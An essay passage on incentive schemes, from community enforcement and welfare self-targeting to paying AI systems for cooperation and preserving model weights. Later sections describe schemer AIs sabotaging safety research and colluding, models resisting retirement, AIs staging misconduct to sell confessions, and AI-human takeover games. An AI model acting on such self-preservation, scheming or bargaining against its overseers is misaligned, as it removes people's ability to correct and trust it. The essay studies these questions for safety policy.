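The experimental game in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future* (Camera and Casari, 2009) provides a convenient numerical example. Four players meet in random pairs. Each player in a pair earns 25 if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 30 and the partner earns 5. After every round there is a 95% chance of another.

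If everyone always cooperates, each player can expect to earn 500 in all. If one player defects, their partner starts defecting too. In the next round, these two have a two-in-three chance of meeting the other two players, after which all four defect for good. The original defector can expect to earn about 239, so the extra 5 in the first round is not worth defecting for.

Players would gain by defecting if they cared less about the future. Let β again be the weight they give to the next round, which here is the 0.95 chance that it happens. Camera and Casari calculate that β must be at least 0.443 to deter defection. If everyone could see every defection, 0.25 would be enough, because punishment would begin at once. Larger groups need a higher β because defection takes longer to spread back to the player who started it.

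Patience alone does not make the threat credible. People who have just met a defector must be willing to defect against their next partners, but they might prefer to keep cooperating to slow the collapse. *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) explains that Kandori's proof deals with this by assuming that a player loses enough by cooperating with a defector. In a large community, that loss would have to be implausibly large.

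Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) removes that requirement by making the punishment milder. After each round everyone sees the same random number, and if it is high enough, they all forgive past defections and start cooperating again. The chance of forgiveness can be set so that someone who has seen no defection is just willing to cooperate. Anyone who has seen one will then prefer to defect, because slowing the spread of defection achieves less once other people are already defecting. Cooperation is then possible in a community of any size, with any prisoner's dilemma payoffs, provided that people are patient enough.

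Ellison also found a way to do without the random number. People can split the rounds into, say, ten separate games, each made up of every tenth round, and respond to a defection only in later rounds of the same game. Someone who weights the next round at 0.99 weights the round ten rounds away at about 0.90, so the punishment matters less to them.

### When people make mistakes

Kandori's strategy is fragile because nobody can tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one. If people defect by accident 1% of the time, a group of four has an 82% chance of getting through five rounds without a mistake, while a group of a hundred has less than a 1% chance. The limit on influence applies here too, because someone who expects cooperation to collapse anyway protects little by cooperating.

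Amnesties let a community recover from occasional accidents, but they help less if some people always defect. Pei points out that after an amnesty, people who have met many defectors may conclude that the community is full of them and see no reason to cooperate. Fudenberg and Wolitzky, in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement*, note that Kandori's model and many later ones leave out mistakes. In their own model, the amount of noise determines how well a community can do.

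The infection also spreads only if people gain by passing it on. Suppose buyers meet random sellers, who can do good or bad work. A buyer cheated by one seller expects the next to be honest, and would only lose by refusing to deal. *Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) shows that cooperation is still possible if the community starts with a period of building trust. In Pei's summary of the argument, a buyer who is cheated during this period waits until it ends before refusing to deal. By then the buyer believes that many others have been cheated too, and that waiting longer would no longer contain the damage.

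### Strangers in the laboratory

In theory, strangers can sustain cooperation this way, but always defecting is also an equilibrium. Camera and Casari tested which outcome people reach. In their main experiment, 160 students at Purdue University played the game in groups of four. Each student played five games, each time with three students they had not played with before.

| What players could see or do | Share of choices that were cooperative |
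|---|---|
| See only their own meetings | 59.5% |
| See everyone's choices, without names | 58.6% |
| See only their own meetings, but pay 5 to cost a partner 10 | 74.2% |
| See everyone's choices, with identities | 81.5% |

Cooperation among complete strangers grew with experience, from 55% in the first two games to 67% in the last two. Players who met a defector usually became less cooperative afterwards, which fits the theory. However, about 40% of choices did not follow the strategy of defecting permanently.

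Showing players everyone's choices without names did not help them cooperate, although in theory it makes punishment faster and cooperation easier. Players tended to respond to defections they had suffered themselves and ignore those in other pairs, apparently because they were reluctant to punish people for what someone else had done. A threat to withdraw a benefit from everyone may be hard to carry out for the same reason.

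Players who had cooperated with a defector paid to punish that defector 58% of the time. The option to punish should have made no difference to players who cared only about money, because using it cost them money and gained them nothing. Players who punished a defector cooperated in the next round 76% of the time, compared with 47% for those who did not punish. Being able to punish the person responsible seems to have made them less inclined to retaliate against the next stranger they played.

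Larger groups cooperated much less. When Camera and Casari ran extra sessions with groups of 14 who saw only their own meetings, cooperation fell to 23.6%. Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, found even less cooperation. They ran 28 sessions with 344 students at the University of Pittsburgh, using payoffs that in theory allow cooperation in groups of up to 30. In groups of 14 with random partners, students cooperated 7.5% of the time, and only 4.5% in the second half of the sessions. Students who kept the same partner throughout a game cooperated 55% of the time, rising to 63%.

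Duffy and Ochs found no significant improvement in groups of six, so group size does not explain everything. Their game was also less favourable to cooperation. The extra gain from defecting against a cooperator was as large as the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, whereas in Camera and Casari's game it was a third as large. Duffy and Ochs's games were also shorter on average, with a 90% chance of another round after each one.

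Telling students what their new partner had done in the previous round did not raise cooperation above 20%. When Duffy and Ochs switched groups that had learned to cooperate in fixed pairs to random partners, cooperation collapsed at once. It recovered just as readily in groups that switched from random partners to fixed pairs.

Many of the students who defected were willing to cooperate if enough others did. In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked students how many of the 13 others would have to cooperate in a single round before they would do so themselves. Between half and four fifths gave a number, typically around eight, and the rest said they would never cooperate. When the same students then played repeatedly with random partners, only about 4% of their choices were cooperative, far too few to persuade those who were waiting for eight others.

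## Benefits that sort agents without the giver identifying them

Many of Duffy and Ochs's students would have cooperated with people like themselves, but nobody could tell which students those were. Charging a fee to join a group for cooperators would not have separated them from the others, because in any single round a student who planned to defect had more to gain from joining than one who planned to cooperate. A rising fee would have deterred the cooperators first.

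An offer separates cooperative people from uncooperative ones only if it is worth more to the cooperative people or is less of a burden to them. People then sort themselves by deciding whether to accept it, which economists call self-selection.

### Offers that only some people accept

Suppose an aid agency works in a district of farmers and raiders and cannot tell them apart. It offers a benefit worth 12 a month to anyone who spends a required number of days at a training centre. A farmer loses 1 for each day spent there, and a raider loses 3. If the agency requires two days, everyone accepts. If it requires six, farmers lose 6 and still accept, while raiders would lose 18 and stay away. Any requirement of more than four and fewer than twelve days separates the two groups. If both groups lost 2 a day, every requirement would attract either both or neither.

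The example meets what economists call the single-crossing condition. However many days the agency already requires, one more day is a greater burden on a raider than on a farmer. The name comes from a graph in which each curve joins the combinations of days and benefit that one person finds equally good. A raider's curve is steeper everywhere, so it can cross a farmer's curve only once.

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) apply this idea to welfare payments in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*. Suppose a government wants to help a worker who can earn only 1 an hour, but it sees people's total earnings and not their hourly wages. A worker who can earn 2 an hour could work less and claim the payment too. If the government sets the earnings limit at 4.375, the amount the low-wage worker would choose to earn, it can pay up to 1.25 without making it worthwhile for the high-wage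 worker to claim. If it lowers the limit to 3.6, it can pay 1.575, because the high-wage worker would have to give up far more income than the low-wage worker to qualify. The lower limit stops the low-wage worker from earning as much as they would like, but the larger payment more than makes up for this.

The type of benefit can also sort people. In another example from Nichols and Zeckhauser, some people who claim a $5,000 payment have $9,000 of hidden income. The government could replace $2,000 of the cash with the kind of basic housing that poor recipients already rent for that price. Poor recipients would be no worse off, but people with hidden income prefer better housing and would value the offer at less than $5,000. They note that critics often accuse real programmes of providing better goods than recipients would choose, and better goods make false claims more attractive.

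### Sorting people and changing what they do

Keeping a benefit away from raiders saves money, but it doesn't necessarily reduce raiding. That depends on why the training centre costs raiders more.

Perhaps the raiders refuse the offer only because they live farther away. A raider who took up farming would face the same long journey and would still refuse. In that case, the agency has sorted the district's residents without giving any of them a reason to change.

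Alternatively, raiders may lose more from a day at the centre because they could have spent it raiding. A raider who took up farming would lose only 1 per day there, like any other farmer, so the offer makes farming more attractive relative to raiding.

| Days required | Added to the value of farming | Added to the value of raiding | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
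| 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no requirement, farmers and raiders gain equally. Farmers' gain relative to raiders' is largest when four days are required, at which point the offer becomes worthless to raiders. Requiring more days only makes the offer worse for farmers.

Nichols and Zeckhauser describe a work requirement that could both sort people and change what they do. People with few alternatives give up little by doing menial work for low pay, while others who do it have less time to earn income they hide from the government.

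Sorting can be enough when the giver is filling a post, because someone who never applies cannot take bribes in it. Klasnja and colleagues' evidence suggests that higher pay for mayors worked partly in this way. The police could also use sorting to decide whom to watch, if most people who refuse an offer are raiders. But once raiders realise this, some will accept the offer to avoid suspicion, and the agency will need a stricter requirement to keep them out.

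### A field test in Indonesia

*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) tested self-selection in an Indonesian programme that pays very poor families about $130 a year for six years. Officials judge eligibility with about 30 questions on easily observed assets, such as whether a household owns a motorbike or what its roof is made of. The test is unreliable. Even the poorest households rarely have more than a 40% chance of passing, while some with more than twice the target income have a 5 to 10% chance.

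The researchers randomly divided 400 villages into two groups. In one, officials visited households they thought might be poor and enrolled those who passed an eligibility test. In the other, households had to travel to a registration site and wait in line to take the same test. They lost at most about half a day's work by applying.

Where households had to apply, recipients consumed 21% less per person than recipients in the other villages, and the very poorest households were twice as likely to receive the money. Alatas and colleagues estimate that a programme with the same budget would reduce the poverty gap (how far people fall below the poverty line) by 29 to 41% more if it required applications. However, only about 60% of the very poor applied.

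Moving the registration site farther away reduced applications from both rich and poor households and did not improve the sorting. Alatas and colleagues' model suggests that richer households stayed away mainly because they expected to fail the test, so even a small inconvenience was enough to deter them.

The same approach could make an unreliable check on cooperation cheaper to run. Suppose a reward is worth 100, and cooperators pass the check 40% of the time and cheats 5%. If applying is free, the reward adds 40 to the value of cooperating and 5 to the value of cheating, a difference of 35. If applying costs 6, cheats stop applying and the difference is 34. The application cost saves the giver the rewards that cheats would have received, but the incentive to cooperate comes from the check, and the application cost does not strengthen it.

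### Paying only for acts that someone can check

A giver who cannot observe most of what an agent does may still be able to check a single act, such as handing over documents that prove a fraud. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes paying AI systems for such acts. A schemer is an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing its own. The paper focuses on early schemers, which have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future.

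In one imagined example, an AI quietly sabotages safety research so that humans will not discover or change its goals. It expects the company to replace it with a more capable model, which might seize power but may not share the earlier AI's goals or reward it for its help. A payment from humans could therefore be the earlier AI's best prospect. In return, it could demonstrate that it is misaligned (that it has goals its developers did not intend), point out security weaknesses, or reveal the signals it uses to collude with other AIs.

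The company would pay by donating to a foundation that promotes the AI's interests, because AIs cannot legally own property or make contracts. Much of the money would probably stay invested until humans could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

Pan (2026), in *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, points out that humans can often check evidence of misalignment immediately but may be able to judge some research only years later. The same delay probably applies to a promise not to seize power.

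Paying for one act can cost far less than paying for general cooperation. In the earlier example from *Risk-Averse AIs*, an AI with a 50% chance of a successful revolt needed about $394 to give up the attempt. If solving a mathematical problem that helps safety researchers reduced that chance to 49%, the same AI would solve it for about $2. But the $2 pays only for the solution, so the AI may still revolt afterwards.

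An AI is likely to lose more by confessing, because the developers may retrain it or withdraw it from use. Even considering an offer is risky if hesitation suggests the AI has something to hide. Pan suggests telling all AIs, including aligned ones, to negotiate as if they were misaligned. Negotiating would then give no evidence of misalignment unless the AI accepted the offer.

The giver also needs a way to reject false confessions, since an AI with no hidden goals could claim to have some and collect the money. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying something for an admission and more for compelling evidence. The comment also warns that some misaligned AIs may be unable to provide evidence that would convince sceptics.

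There is still little direct evidence on whether such payments work. The funding proposal *Using deals to find misalignment in current AI models* suggests testing this by offering an AI a $100 donation to a foundation of its choice for each misalignment it finds, and comparing the results with those of an AI that receives no offer.

### Deciding what to pay for

Lukas Finnveden is an analyst at Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that published the early-deals proposal. He compares four ways to set the payment. Developers could pay AIs for their labour, pay for results, negotiate terms with them, or pay enough that an AI does not regret having helped.

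Finnveden considers payment for labour the least promising, because most of the benefit would come from a few pieces of information rather than steady work. An AI may need only an afternoon to reveal a serious flaw in its training.

Payment for results fits such cases better, but the value of a result is hard to define. Suppose an AI reports a security weakness that could have cost a company $1 million, and another AI would have found it a week later. The company could value the report at the full $1 million or only at what a week's protection is worth. Finnveden therefore prefers specific offers, such as a fixed sum for convincing evidence of misalignment, to a general formula.

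Negotiation avoids this problem because both sides agree on a price in advance. But an AI may reveal that it is misaligned by opening negotiations. Finnveden's "no regret" rule is meant to cover this risk. If an AI helps because it reasonably believes its help will be useful, the company later tries to pay it enough that it is glad it helped.

The drawback of this rule is that it gives more to AIs with worse intentions. Suppose one AI helps by giving up a plan it values at 50, while another, which has scruples about harming people, gives up only 5. The unscrupulous AI must receive ten times as much to avoid regretting its decision. Finnveden finds this unfair and notes that it could encourage AIs to make their preferences more aggressive. Better technology might later detect such changes, and developers could refuse to compensate AIs for them.

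### Paying for confessions can encourage misconduct

The Transformer news article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes offering an AI $5,000 for each piece of evidence it provides of its past scheming. The AI could take this as a reason to scheme, avoid getting caught and keep the evidence to sell.

For example, an agent with a gap of −10 behaves honestly without any reward. If the giver offers 20 for a confession and the agent thinks it has an 80% chance of collecting, the offer adds 16 to the value of misbehaving and then confessing, so that option is now better than honesty by 6. The offer may still be worth making if it exposes a serious danger, but the giver has to count both the misconduct it reveals and any it causes.

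The giver could pay only for reports of misconduct that happened before it announced the offer, though repeating such offers would carry the same risk as repeatedly offering help to illegal miners. Paying for reports of security weaknesses is safer, as long as the agent did not create the weaknesses.

As another approach, *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests giving an AI money to spend on almost anything. A misaligned AI might reveal its goals by what it bought. The AI would not have to misbehave to get the money, so the gift would not reward misconduct. An AI that suspected a test could buy something harmless, but it would lose the chance to spend the money on what it wanted.

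### Investigating later

A giver could avoid rewarding misconduct by rewarding only agents with a clean record, but it may not yet be able to tell which agents those are. It can promise to find out later. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* argues that checking whether AIs cooperated will be extremely cheap once much more advanced AI exists. Stastny and colleagues expect future investigators to have more capable AIs that they can trust, and tools for examining an old AI's motives directly. The company would have to keep the AI and records of what it did until then.

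Let v be the chance that an investigation reaches the right verdict, and t the chance that it takes place and the giver pays accordingly. An agent that cooperates receives the reward with probability tv, and one that does not receives it with probability t(1 − v). The reward must therefore be

B ≥ G / [t(2v − 1)].

Suppose the gap is 9. An investigation today would be right 55% of the time, and the agent is 95% sure that the giver would deliver the reward, so the reward has to be about 95. In ten years an investigation would be right 95% of the time, but the agent sees only a 60% chance that the giver will still keep the promise, so the reward has to be about 17. If the agent doesn't mind waiting, the delay allows a smaller reward as long as the agent's trust in the promise stays above about 11%.

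The more an agent discounts the future, the more it must be promised if payment is delayed. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, the AI that needed $394 immediately would need about $633 after a five-year wait if it discounts the future at 10% a year, and nearly $3,000 at 50% a year. The giver can invest the money in the meantime, so delaying payment to a patient agent may cost the giver little extra.

Stastny and colleagues note that a delayed reward also gives the AI a stake in a future where humans are in control, much as a government pension gives citizens a stake in the existing order.

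### Whether agents will believe the promise

AIs have good reasons to doubt such promises, since researchers often test AIs in invented situations and developers control most of what AIs see. In *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Finnveden points out that an AI might reveal evidence of its misalignment and never be paid, because the offer was only an experiment. Finnveden proposes that companies list the situations in which honest negotiation would be valuable, and avoid deceiving AIs about whether they are in one.

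Keeping small promises may help too. For instance, Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish donated the money they had offered Claude 3 Opus in an experiment. A company can also compensate for distrust by offering more, but Stastny and colleagues warn that too large an offer may itself be hard to believe.

Pan thinks developers should consider prioritizing deals that both sides can complete soon, with payments that humans cannot easily take back. A promise about the distant future is harder to make credible, partly because the developer may have no authority over the resources it promises. Even money in an AI's own account is insecure if the law does not protect the AI's property. Prompt payment avoids much of this difficulty, but it cannot reward cooperation that nobody can yet verify.

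### Choosing between the schemes

| Scheme | Cost to the giver | Likely error | What agents must believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted benefit | Benefits for nearly everyone | Paying agents whose behaviour does not change | The benefit will continue |
| Self-selection | Benefits for everyone who accepts | Putting off cooperators who find the requirement hard | The offer is genuine |
| Payment for a checkable act | Payments and checks | Rewarding misconduct that agents staged in order to confess | Payment will follow the act |
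| Later investigation | Rewards, records and investigations | Reaching the wrong verdict | The giver will still be able and willing to pay |

In the earlier population of 1,000 agents, an untargeted benefit cost 16,650 and changed the behaviour of 50 of them. A reward of about 17, paid after an investigation that is right 95% of the time, could persuade the same 50. Excluding the cost of investigating, the average cost is about 8,150 if the giver has a 60% chance of paying and the agents know it. If the giver is certain to pay but the agents think the chance is 60%, the cost rises to about 13,600, so distrust removes most of the saving.

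Self-selection is most useful when the giver is choosing people for a post, or when misconduct itself makes the requirement harder to meet. Payment for a checkable act is better when a single piece of information, such as evidence that a widely used AI is misaligned, would be very valuable. Later investigation suits patient agents whose conduct leaves good records. An untargeted benefit is better when evidence is easy to fake, when agents would not trust a later verdict, or when the giver can easily extend the benefit to everyone.

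Combining the schemes can weaken them. Pan observes that if developers already give AIs everything they want that costs little to provide, they have less left to offer in a deal. But withholding those things may be wrong if they matter to the AI and cost almost nothing. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* also suggests that an AI whose wants are satisfied might concentrate on helping with work that humans find hard to check, where payment for verified acts is least useful. A developer could give every AI the low-cost things and keep larger payments for evidence, but those payments would then motivate only AIs that still wanted more.

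## Untargeted benefits for AI systems

At little cost, a developer can promise not to delete any of its AIs. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. With them and the right software, the company could run a model again years after retiring it.

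Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives four reasons for the policy. Some users value particular models, researchers want to compare old models with new ones, and models might have interests that retirement affects. The fourth reason is safety, because in tests some Claude models took harmful actions when they expected a newer version to replace them and had no other recourse. Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but it misbehaved when the test left it no ethical options.

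Anthropic's promise to store retired models is an untargeted benefit because it covers models that resist retirement as well as models that accept it. The benefit is modest. Anthropic does not promise to keep old models running, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. It interviews models when it retires them and records their preferences, but does not promise to act on those preferences.

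Anthropic has given one model, Claude Opus 3, more than storage. It retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers, as Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains. Opus 3 had also said it would like to share its thoughts unprompted, so the company gave it a newsletter and planned to publish its weekly essays for at least three months. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models. It chose Opus 3 partly for its character and popularity, so continued access looks more like a reward for being a good model than storage does.

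### How storage changes the choice to resist

Suppose a model values continued deployment at 10, storage at 6 and deletion at 0. An attempt to prevent its retirement has a 0.2 chance of success and lowers the model's payoff by 1 whether or not it succeeds. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured these values for a real model.

| What the company does with retired models | Value of accepting retirement | Value of resisting |
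|---|---|---|
| Deletes them all | 0 | 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 |
| Stores them all | 6 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 − 1 = 5.8 |
| Stores only those that did not resist | 6 | 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 |

If the company deletes retired models, the model gains 2 on average by resisting and loses 1, so it resists. If the company stores them, successful resistance raises the model's payoff only from 6 to 10. A 0.2 chance of gaining 4 is worth 0.8, which is less than the 1 it loses by resisting, so the model accepts retirement.

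The margin is narrow because storage also benefits models that resist and fail. It adds 6 to the value of accepting retirement and 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 to the value of resisting. Accepting gains 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 relative to resisting, slightly more than the gap of 1. A model that valued storage at 4 would still resist.

For a model with these preferences, storage raises the chance of success above which it would resist from 10% to 25%. The promise of storage therefore changes the behavior only of models whose chances are between 10% and 25%. For the promise to work on the model in the example, that model must also be at least 83% sure of being stored. Anthropic promises storage only for as long as the company exists, so a model that doubted the company's future might still resist.

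Anthropic could get a much stronger effect by storing only models that had not resisted. If it noticed every failed attempt, the relative gain would be the full 6, and the model would accept retirement unless its chance of success was above 70%. But a model that had misbehaved once would lose nothing more by misbehaving again. Deleting it would also destroy evidence about why it misbehaved. It is also debatable whether deleting the model would count as withholding a benefit or as a threat of the kind Carlsmith warns against.

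The calculation also assumes that successful resistance keeps a model in use permanently. If resistance could only postpone the model's retirement by a year, the company would store it afterwards anyway. Storage would then benefit the model almost as much if it succeeded as if it failed, so the promise would do very little to discourage resistance.

### Objections to keeping old models

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks Anthropic should not have made the promise. He argues in *On model weight preservation* that people should not have developed and deployed an AI if they need a policy to avoid provoking it into dangerous behaviour. On this view, organising society to avoid angering AIs already goes too far.

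This is a good argument for caution about what to build, but a company still has to decide what to do with a model it has already built. It could refuse to deploy models it considers dangerous and still store the rest, in case it has misjudged one of them. The objection is stronger if the promise makes the company feel safer about deploying a model it should have held back.

Häggström also imagines that, after releasing a model, Anthropic discovers it has extremely dangerous abilities, such as skill at designing biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because outsiders could steal them or an AI could copy them out of the company. Häggström concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in such a case, and that the case is plausible enough that the company should not have made the promise. In reply, a reader suggests keeping the model in a secure offline facility,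 where researchers could study it, and perhaps setting a date for its permanent deletion.

*Model weight preservation*, an essay on Anthropic's policy, finds this concern fairly compelling but argues that an absolute promise would not be credible anyway, because a model could foresee that the company would break it in an emergency. A promise with exceptions for safety might be easier to believe.

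A rare exception would only slightly weaken the incentive for an ordinary model. The model in the example needs to be 83% sure of storage, so it would still accept retirement if it thought the exception had a 10% chance of applying to it. But a model that knows it has dangerous abilities would expect the exception to apply, and it probably has a better chance of resisting. The promise would therefore be weakest for the models that most need a reason to cooperate. Offline storage without a deletion date would preserve more of the incentive, but it would require guarding the weights indefinitely.

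### Whether models would value storage

An AI company runs many copies of a model at once, and a single conversation may pass between several machines. If a model cares about its survival, it is unclear what would have to survive. The model might identify with its weights, a copy running on a particular machine, or a single conversation.

*Model weight preservation* compares stored weights to stored DNA. If someone used your stored DNA after your death to create a person who led a wonderful life, you would not have survived, and that person's happiness would not make up for anything you had suffered. The comparison is imperfect because weights hold most of a model's psychology, whereas DNA does not hold a person's memories or character. The essay replies that if someone in a distant galaxy happened to have both your DNA and your psychology, that person's survival would not be yours either.

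Preserving every machine that had run a model might do more for its survival than storing its weights, but it would be absurdly expensive. Three AI models consulted for the essay estimated that storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5's weights would cost less than $100 a year, and that preserving all the hardware would cost between a million and a hundred million times as much.

Deterrence depends on whether the model wants storage, regardless of who is right about survival, and there is little evidence on whether models want it. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally expressed sadness about conversations ending and a sense that the copy in the conversation dies, which storing the weights would not prevent. In conversations with the essay's author, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 preferred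 modification of their weights to exact preservation. All of this evidence comes from models' self-reports, and Anthropic acknowledges that the context of an interview and the model's trust in the company can bias the model's answers.

A developer could train models to want storage and then provide it. The essay notes that training them to want two and two to make four would also work, and that this preference would be even easier to satisfy. A preference for storage might displace a more dangerous preference for staying switched on, but so might other preferences. The essay also warns against manipulating models into believing that storage guarantees their survival, because an intelligent model might detect the manipulation and regard its developer as an adversary.

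Storage may still have some value to a model that does not care about it for its own sake. Carlsmith notes that saving an AI's weights makes the AI more likely to receive any long-term reward humans have promised it, because a deleted model could not receive it. *Model weight preservation* predicts that most of the benefit will come from the precedent, since future models will learn how companies treated earlier ones.

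### Rights to property and contracts

A company can change its policy at any time, so some scholars prefer to give AIs legal rights. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting advanced AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them, as corporations already can. The argument concerns AIs that are roughly as capable as humans and have somewhat different goals from ours. It does not depend on whether those AIs are conscious.

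Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. The company has good reason to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the company's, and the AI has good reason to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game between AIs and humans. For humans, "attack" includes shutting the AIs down or changing their goals. Each cell lists the AIs' payoff first.

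| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If both attack, each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it could have had. Threatening AIs with further punishment does not help, because they already expect the worst.

A right not to be deleted could improve matters. Humans would still make the AIs work for them, but would treat them a little better. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys receives 1,500 with this right, and humans receive 3,500. The AIs do better by obeying than by going to war, which would give them 1,000, and humans do better by exploiting the AIs than by leaving them alone.

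This peace depends on the exact payoffs. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought in 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AIs more than 1,000 of that to make them obey, which would leave humans with less than 3,000. Humans would then do better by leaving obedient AIs alone, but the AIs would respond by attacking, and the peace would collapse.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that humans would honour such a right, because whatever the AIs gain from it, humans lose. This objection is much weaker for storage alone, because a company has little reason to break a promise that costs less than $100 a year. The objection applies better to a right that would stop the company from using an old model's computers to run a new one.

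Trade is different because both sides gain. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. If neither side can enforce the deal, each is tempted to take what the other provides and give nothing back. If courts can make whoever breaks the deal pay damages, both do better by honoring it. In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack.

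Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades, but that is true only if both sides are very patient. If each trade counts for less than 0.9994 times as much as the one before, their total value never reaches 5,000. To reach that total, an AI that traded once a day could discount the future by at most about 20% a year, and one that traded once a week by about 3%. Larger or growing trades would allow steeper discounting.

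Even with contracts, each side will attack if it expects the other to. Suppose that a lifetime of trade is worth 5,100 and there is a 10% chance that the other side will attack. On average, trading is then worth 4,590 and attacking 4,600, so attacking is slightly better. If trade were worth 10,000, it would remain the better choice until the chance of an attack reached about 83%. Salib and Goldstein think the law could also help here, because granting AIs rights would signal that humans intended to trade.

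Rights of this kind are an untargeted benefit if every AI receives them. Like a government pension, they discourage revolt more than quiet theft, because a war would destroy the courts and trading partners that make the rights valuable. But once AIs own things, courts can fine them in proportion to the offence.

The evidence that trade prevents violence comes from humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but neither study involved a party that could do without its trading partners altogether.

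### What rights might let AIs do

An AI that can earn money can also spend it on becoming more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein describe two sides with equal chances of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side can expect to get 40% of the resources by fighting, so both are better off with any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. If AIs were one side and used their earnings to raise their chance of winning to 90%, they could expect 72% from fighting and would accept no less in peacetime. The benefit would have made fighting, their best uncooperative option, more attractive, just as aid makes raiding more attractive when raiders can use it to buy weapons.

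Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. The law might forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to invest in weapons and political influence, and might require them to keep records of how they use computing power. Salib and Goldstein also would not give AIs a right to privacy, to reproduce or to improve themselves. These restrictions make sense, but they bring back the problem of detection, because a regulator would have to notice the forbidden spending before the AI became too strong to punish.

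AIs might also stop needing human workers. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. She saves $200 by paying an accountant $300 instead, even if the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, a very capable AI might hire humans for work that is not worth its time.

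This argument shows that humans could have something to sell, but not that they could earn enough to live on. Salib and Goldstein accept that if AIs were short of something humans need to survive, such as energy, keeping humans alive could cost the AIs more than human work was worth. Mohseni's model of what an independent AI would concede in a bargain raises a similar worry.

Other critics fear that an AI with rights would be harder to switch off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) cites the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark as examples. It replies that suspending an AI while storing its weights and current state is very different from destroying it. American law already allows the state to restrict people's liberty for public safety, as in quarantine or detention before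 trial. Alexander and Simon argue that it could likewise let the state suspend a dangerous AI, even one that was legally a person with a right to go on existing.

Storage is essential to their argument because it makes the suspension reversible. They do not think today's language models qualify as persons. They regard a ban on building AIs that would qualify as a possible plan A, and their own proposal as plan B. They also point out that a state can dissolve a corporation at its discretion, so an AI with only a corporation's rights could legally be switched off. That power makes such rights less reassuring to the AI, which may want rights that no government can revoke if there is a conflict over its existence.

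*Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further, proposing that AIs should own their weights and the computers they need to exist, and that this right should be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. It argues that AIs would stay loyal afterwards partly because the arrangement would protect them from one another. That may be true if AIs fear each other more than they fear humans. But if an AI keeps its computers however it behaves, the threat of losing them can't motivate it to behave well. The more secure the right, the closer the proposal comes to the equal-gain case. Owning its computers would also make the AI less dependent on human help.

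### AIs with better options

Carlsmith's main doubt about rewarding cooperation is that a superintelligent AI might easily take whatever humans had offered it. In the storage example, the promise fails once the chance of successful resistance rises above 25%. No promise of storage would work on a model that was certain to succeed in resisting, unless the model valued storage almost as much as continued deployment.

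Humans may also have to compete with other AIs. Carlsmith imagines a group of AIs that plans to seize power and offers rewards to any AI that joins it, which could start a bidding war. Suppose the group promises to run the retired model on far more computers than it has now, which makes successful resistance worth 14 to the model instead of 10. The model then gains 0.2 × (14 − 6) = 1.6 by resisting and loses 1, so it resists again. Storage would have to be worth at least 9 to prevent this.

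Carlsmith is most hopeful about rewards for earlier, weaker AIs, whose work could help people learn to give later systems safe motives. Rewards might still matter to a superintelligence if developers had partly succeeded in limiting its options, or if its motives were less bad than they could have been. Rewards are also more effective when a small amount can satisfy what an AI wants.

### Promises that AIs have reason to doubt

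A promise can fail because it is false or because the AI cannot know that it is true, and Carlsmith treats these as separate problems. A laboratory can easily keep a promise about how it will treat an AI next week, since it controls those conditions. Promises about the distant future are harder to keep, as Pan also points out.

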